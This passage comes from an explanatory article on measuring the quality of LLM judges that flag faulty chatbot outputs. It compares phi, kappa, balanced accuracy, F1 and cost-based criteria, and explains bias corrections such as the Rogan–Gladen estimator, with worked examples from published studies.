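In practice, the savings were often well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on MMLU, and the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when one of the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no answers increased the gain, but it still exceeded two only for models weaker than the judge.

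The limit does not apply if judging an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label worth up to four. Dorner and colleagues also suggest training a specialised judge where enough data exists, and dividing the items into groups before sampling. In their tests of leading models, however, grouping rarely raised the gain above two.

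### Counting incoherent dialogues or finding them

The SODA judges show why the best measure depends on the task. Suppose they had the same error rates on 10,000 new dialogues, 1,200 of them incoherent. If a developer knew those error rates, each judge label would be worth φ² of a human label for estimating the fault share. The results would be (own calculation):

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
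| Incoherent dialogues found | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 0 | 400 |
| Equivalent number of human labels for estimating the fault share | 740 | 275 |

The correlation ranks the judges correctly for estimating how many dialogues are incoherent. GPT-3.5's single correct flag in the experiment was more useful for that estimate than GPT-4's six flags. But the ranking is wrong for finding the incoherent dialogues, because GPT-4 finds twice as many as GPT-3.5. Neither judge is good at either task. Both miss at least 1,000 of the 1,200 incoherent dialogues, and people could estimate the incoherent share more precisely by reading 750 dialogues than either judge could by labelling all 10,000.

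A single false alarm by GPT-3.5 in the original 100 dialogues would have reduced the value of its 10,000 labels to that of about 280 human labels, almost the same as for GPT-4 (own calculation).

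## What should be reported besides the correlation?

GPT-3.5 had a higher correlation than GPT-4 on the SODA dialogues, but other measures computed from the same four counts reverse the order. The last column of this table shows a judge that flags nothing (own calculation):

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.272 | 0.166 | Undefined |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.33 | Undefined |
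| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| F1, coherent dialogues | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| F1, incoherent dialogues | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.542 | 0.561 | 0.5 |

GPT-3.5 is ahead on the first four measures and GPT-4 on the last three. GPT-4 found one more incoherent dialogue than GPT-3.5 but raised four more false alarms. Accuracy counts every error equally, so GPT-4 scores three points lower than GPT-3.5, and also lower than the judge that never flags a dialogue.

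GPT-4 has the higher F1 on incoherent dialogues because it catches twice as many of them, while the denominator of F1, the number of incoherent dialogues plus the number flagged, rises only from 13 to 18. If coherent is treated as the positive class, GPT-4 has the lower F1. Someone could easily make that switch by accident, because Mendonça and colleagues coded coherent dialogues as 1, and software often treats the label 1 as positive.

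Phi, kappa and Youden's J all start from the same quantity, D = hits × correct passes − false alarms × misses, and divide it by different things:

J = D / (faulty × sound)

κ = 2D / (faulty × passed + sound × flagged)

φ = D / √(faulty × sound × flagged × passed)

GPT-4's D is 1.45 times GPT-3.5's. The denominator of J is the same for both judges, so GPT-4's J is also 1.45 times GPT-3.5's, and its balanced accuracy is therefore higher too. Kappa's denominator is 1.30 times as large for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's kappa is only slightly higher. Phi's denominator is 2.39 times as large, so GPT-4's phi is lower (own calculation).

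None of these measures makes up for having only 12 incoherent dialogues. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in balanced accuracy by 0.019, while the standard errors are about 0.04 for GPT-3.5 and 0.055 for GPT-4. If GPT-4 had found one incoherent dialogue instead of two, its balanced accuracy would have been 0.519, below GPT-3.5's (own calculation).

### Does kappa solve the problem of rare faults?

Researchers often choose kappa because they expect it to handle rare classes well. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested whether LLM judges could assess chatbots' replies to people with psychosis. They preferred kappa to F1 because they considered it robust to class imbalance. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

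Kappa corrects for one effect of imbalance, since a judge that flags nothing scores 0 however rare the faults are. But its value also depends on the share of faulty items. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, held recall at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 10% and varied only that share. Kappa fell from 0.700 when half of the items were faulty to 0.014 when one in a thousand was, while balanced accuracy stayed at 0.850. At SODA's fault share of 12%, the same rates would give a kappa of 0.57 (own calculation).

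The cause is the correction for chance. When nearly all items are sound and the judge passes most of them, the judge and the humans would agree on most items even if their answers were unrelated. Baygin and colleagues give two sets of 100 items with the same 85% agreement:

| Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 9 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
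| 80 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

Kappa can be lower without the raters being worse, so kappa values are hard to compare even within one study. Reese and colleagues used seven yes/no criteria, and kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge and the criterion. They plausibly attribute the differences between criteria to ambiguity, but how often the right answer was "yes" could also have contributed.

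Kappa penalises a judge for flagging too many or too few items, so it is a reasonable choice, but only when the judge has to reproduce the human labels themselves. David Powers goes further in *Evaluation* (2020, first appeared in 2011), where he sees no situation in which kappa would be preferable to correlation as a measure of agreement.

### The argument for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues wanted to choose judges for comparing how often different models misbehave. They required a measure of judge quality that does not change with the share of faults in the labelled dataset, does not depend on which class is called "positive", and reflects performance on both classes.

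Their derivation starts from the flag rate. If a share x of a model's responses is faulty, the judge flags a share

y = Rx + F(1 − x) = F + (R − F)x

where R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate. On a plot of y against x, this is a straight line that starts at F and has slope R − F, which is J. Two models whose fault shares differ by Δx will therefore differ in flag rate by J × Δx. Since a larger J preserves more of the true difference, Collot and colleagues recommend the judge with the largest J. They report it as balanced accuracy, (J + 1)/2, because readers are used to a scale from 0 to 1.

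They illustrate the choice with two pairs of judges, each tested on 1,000 items. The F1, phi and kappa values here are own calculations from the published counts and rates:

| | Case 1, Judge A | Case 1, Judge B | Case 2, Judge A | Case 2, Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 63 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| Misses | 20 | 36 | 150 | 160 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct passes | 784 | 848 | 780 | 800 |
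| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| F1, faulty items | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Phi | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0.353 | 0.408 |
| Kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0.298 | 0.286 |

Collot and colleagues consider Judge A better in both cases, although its accuracy is lower in both. They did not compute a correlation. In the first case, phi is higher for Judge A, but the two judges are practically tied. In the second, phi is clearly higher for Judge B, the one they reject. Kappa is higher for Judge B in the first case and for Judge A in the second.

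They also ran a simulation with 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models, with fault shares between 1% and 50%, and three judges, whose recall and false-alarm rate were random numbers between 0 and 1. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Each measure then selected a judge from a separate labelled dataset:

| Measure used to select the judge | Selected the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
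|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Average F1 of the two classes | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1, faulty items | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy was still the best measure when faults were rare, while the loss from using accuracy more than doubled. Every measure performed better with larger labelled datasets, but improved little beyond about 1,000 to 2,000 items.

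### What balanced accuracy leaves out

The simulation is good evidence against accuracy and F1, but it does not test correlation, because Collot and colleagues did not include phi or kappa. Its judges are also unusual. The rates at which they flag faulty and sound responses are both random, so half of them flag sound responses more often than faulty ones, and only one in twenty has a false-alarm rate below 5% (own calculation). Cautious judges like GPT-3.5, for which phi and J differ most, are therefore rare in the simulation.

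The derivation covers the size of the measured difference but not the random noise around it. Phi reflects both, so it is the better guide to how many items a judge needs to detect a small difference between two models. In the second case, Judge A would need about a third more items than Judge B (own calculation). Judge B may then be the better choice for Collot and colleagues' purpose, if its false-alarm rate is in fact close to zero.

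Collot and colleagues dismiss kappa and correlation for another reason, arguing that these measure consistency between two raters, whereas a judge should be accurate against the ground truth. This distinction matters little here, because a correlation with the true labels also measures accuracy against them. For a quality like coherence, human judgments are the only ground truth available.

Balanced accuracy also gives the two error rates equal weight, although one kind of error may do much more harm. The paper acknowledges this and notes that a safety team may care mainly about recall. It recommends reading balanced accuracy together with the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. It also mentions that methods for correcting a judge's bias save many human labels only when the judge's ratings correlate highly with human ratings.

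### The dispute over phi and balanced accuracy

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers debated these measures before anyone used them on AI judges. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommended phi, another name for the MCC, over accuracy and F1, which can be misleadingly high on imbalanced data. In 2021, Chicco and colleagues also recommended it over balanced accuracy.

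Chicco and colleagues call balanced accuracy misleading in one of their examples. With the classes swapped to fit a judge that looks for faults, the example has 100,010 dialogues, 10 of them faulty. The judge finds nine of the 10 but also flags 10,000 sound dialogues, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, while its phi is 0.027.

Their general argument concerns four rates: recall, precision, the share of sound items that the judge passes and the share of passed items that are sound. A high phi guarantees that all four are high. High balanced accuracy guarantees only three, and in the example the exception is precision. High accuracy or a high F1 guarantees only two.

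A low phi is less informative, because any of the four rates could be causing it. The judge in the example would be useless for automatically deleting faulty dialogues, but people who read only the dialogues it flags would see nine of the ten faults while reading a tenth of the dataset. Chicco and colleagues similarly note that a medical test with low precision can still identify patients who are almost certainly healthy.

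However, they too recommend J for comparing datasets with different fault shares, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Within one dataset, phi has the advantage of reflecting precision.

Appeals to general opinion do not settle the matter. *Never mind the metrics* traced the often-repeated statement that phi is "generally regarded as" a balanced measure to edits by anonymous Wikipedia users. It also found that a study later cited in support had made only a narrower claim.

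Ferrer objects that phi rewards lopsided answers, and has a similar objection to F1. If two judges make the same number of errors, F1 is higher for the one that flags more items, whether or not those flags are correct.

### Letting the costs decide

Ferrer's alternative is to state what each error costs and add up the costs. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs c. The total is then

cost = c × misses + false alarms

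On the SODA dialogues, this is 11c for GPT-3.5 and 10c + 4 for GPT-4. GPT-4 is better if a miss costs more than four false alarms. Two strategies that need no judge belong in the comparison as well. Flagging nothing costs 12c, and flagging everything costs 88. The same sums for both pairs of judges from Collot and colleagues show which option is cheapest at each value of c (own calculation):

| Dataset | Flag nothing | Judge that flags less | Judge that flags more | Flag everything |
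|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Never cheapest | Below 4 (GPT-3.5) | 4 to 8.4 (GPT-4) | Above 8.4 |
| Collot, case 1 | Below 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 (Judge B) | 4 to 39 (Judge A) | Above 39 |
| Collot, case 2 | Never cheapest | Below 2 (Judge B) | 2 to 5.2 (Judge A) | Above 5.2 |

If missing an incoherent dialogue is as bad as 20 false alarms, neither SODA judge is worth using, and people should read every dialogue. None of the measures in the first table shows this.

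Ferrer points out that balanced accuracy has a value of c built in, equal to the number of sound items per faulty item. This is 7.3 for SODA, 11 for Collot's first case and 4 for the second. Each value falls in the range where the judge that flags more does the least harm, so balanced accuracy ranks that judge first in all three cases. But the value comes from the make-up of the dataset. Adding 100 coherent dialogues to SODA would raise it from 7.3 to 15.7 (own calculation), although a missed incoherent dialogue would do no more harm than before.

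To make costs easier to interpret, Ferrer divides them by the cost of flagging nothing or of flagging everything, whichever is lower. A result above 1 means that using the judge is worse than ignoring the items and following the better of those two strategies. At c = 1, GPT-3.5 scores 0.92 and GPT-4 scores 1.17. At c = 5, they score 0.92 and 0.90, and at c = 20 they score 2.5 and 2.3 (own calculation).

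Costs can also determine the cut-off for a judge that gives numerical scores. Baygin and colleagues simulated a classifier on data with 10% positives, where a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. They chose each cut-off on one set of 2,000 cases and tested it on another:

| How they chose the cut-off | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 473.5 |
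| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 414.0 |
| Highest J | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 308.0 |
| Lowest cost | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 279.5 |
| Recall of at least 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 274.0 |

The cut-off with the best F1 had the highest cost. The cut-off with the lowest cost on the first set had only the second-lowest on the new cases, by a small margin, so even a cut-off chosen by cost needs checking on separate data.

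A developer may not know c exactly, but a rough range is often enough. If the counts are accurate, a developer who is sure that a miss is worse than five false alarms but not as bad as eight has a reason to prefer GPT-4.

### Correcting a measured fault rate

The share of dialogues that a judge flags is usually a biased estimate of the share that is faulty. GPT-4 flagged 6% of the SODA dialogues when 12% were incoherent. If recall and the false-alarm rate are known, solving the flag-rate equation for the fault share removes the bias:

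fault share = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. In one of their simulations, the judge flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so the raw flag rate is too high when fewer than 25% of answers are wrong and too low when more are. With 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones, confidence intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true share of wrong answers, except when that share was near a few specific values. Intervals around the corrected rate contained the true share about 95% of the time.

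Dividing by a small J makes the correction unstable because it magnifies every error in the numerator. GPT-4's J on SODA is 0.12, so if it flagged 8% of a new chatbot's dialogues instead of 6%, the corrected fault share would rise from 12% to 28.5%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. If it were 7%, which is well within its confidence interval, a flag rate of 6% would give a negative corrected fault share (own calculation).

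Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula. With n new dialogues, and with n₁ faulty and n₀ sound dialogues that people have labelled, the standard error is approximately

√( q(1 − q)/n + p²R(1 − R)/n₁ + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/n₀ ) / J

where q is the flag rate and p is the fault share. Labelling more new dialogues with the judge shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited new dialogues, the 100 labelled SODA dialogues would leave GPT-4's estimate with a standard error of 19 percentage points. A much better judge, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, would have one of 4.5 points. If people read 100 of the new chatbot's dialogues and ignored the judge, the standard error would be only 3.2 points (own calculation).

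The correction therefore saves human work only if the judge is very good. Under the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a judge with equal error rates on both classes needs a J of at least 0.84 when 12% of items are faulty. Such a judge errs on no more than about 8% of each class (own calculation). Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

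Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction to prediction-powered inference because it still works when the share of faulty dialogues differs between the labelled dataset and the new dialogues. Suppose 12% of a chatbot's new dialogues are faulty, and the judge with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 18.4% of them. In a separate dataset labelled by people, half of the dialogues are faulty and the judge flags 45%. Because the judge's figure is five points too low in the labelled dataset, basic prediction-powered inference adds five points to the 18.4% and estimates 23.4%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.184 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 12%, which is the correct share (own calculation).

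### When error rates differ between chatbots

The correction still assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same on the new dialogues as on the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when developers measure these rates once and apply them to several models. If the rates differ between models, the correction multiplies the resulting error by 1/J. For example, two equally good chatbots might have flag rates that differ by 2.6 points only because the judge raises more false alarms on one of them. After correction, this false difference grows to 3.7 points if J is 0.7 and 22 points if J is 0.12 (own calculation).

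Fiedler found such a failure on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The judges had to decide whether answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were correct. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The estimated leads were:

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
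| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw labels put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the mistake about two to three times as large. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have had no warning. Using separate error rates gave intervals about 100 points wide. Only prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, but it overestimated the lead.

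Reporting the judges' error rates separately for each model would have revealed the problem. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The shared correction can still mislead when J is similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the judges' J values did not differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead of 6 to 9 points when the true difference was 0.3 points.

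Fiedler recommends reporting recall, the false-alarm rate and J for each model, with confidence intervals, along with the difference in J between the models. If J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion, since picking the correction that gives the nicest result would not remove the problem. Measuring the rates for each model also takes much of the human labour that using the same rates for all of them was supposed to save.

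### A minimum set of figures

The four counts matter most, because a reader can calculate every measure in this section from them. For the SODA judges, a full report would fit in a small table (own calculation, with 95% Wilson intervals):

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent dialogues in the dataset | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Hits and misses | 1 and 11 | 2 and 10 |
| False alarms and correct passes | 0 and 88 | 4 and 84 |
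| Recall | 8% (1% to 35%) | 17% (5% to 45%) |
| False-alarm rate | 0% (0% to 4%) | 5% (2% to 11%) |
| Total errors | 11 | 14 |
| Total errors if the judge never flags | 12 | 12 |
| Phi | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Phi is worth keeping because it shows how useful the labels are for estimating and comparing fault rates. Readers need the number of incoherent dialogues to judge how far to trust the recall, and the never-flag row to see how little an accuracy of 0.89 means on this dataset. If the judge gives scores, the report should also state the cut-off and how the researchers chose it.

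Reports should include human performance on the same task, because it shows what a judge could realistically achieve. Reese and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 between their two raters alongside the judges' values, which makes Gemini's 0.75 look good. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the judges were compared with a consensus and the raters with each other. It would be more informative to treat one annotator as the judge and report that person's recall and false-alarm rate against the other annotators. If an annotator finds only half of the dialogues that the others call incoherent, a judge with a recall of 50% is doing as well as can be expected. Mendonça and colleagues published a correlation for their annotators but not these rates. Releasing each annotator's labels would let readers calculate them.

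When faults are rare, researchers can collect more of them on purpose, but they need to say how. If they find the extra faults without using the judge under test, the judge's recall and false-alarm rate need no adjustment, as long as the extra faults are as hard to detect as ordinary ones. Precision, accuracy, kappa and phi need adjusting because they depend on the share of items that are faulty. Ferrer combines the two error rates from the enriched dataset with the share of faults expected in practice, which avoids discarding any labelled items.

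If researchers use the judge's flags to choose which items people rate, even recall needs reweighting. For example, if people read 50 of the 100 dialogues that a judge flagged and 50 of the 900 that it passed, each flagged dialogue they read represents two, and each passed dialogue represents 18. If they find faults in 25 of the flagged dialogues and three of the passed ones, the judge flagged an estimated 50 faulty dialogues and missed 54. Its estimated recall is then 48%, compared with 89% without the weights.

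The weighted estimate is unbiased for the totals but imprecise, because it depends on the few faults found among the passed dialogues. If there had been one such fault instead of three, the estimated recall would be 74%, and with five it would be 36% (own calculation). Only reading more of the dialogues that the judge passed would narrow that range.
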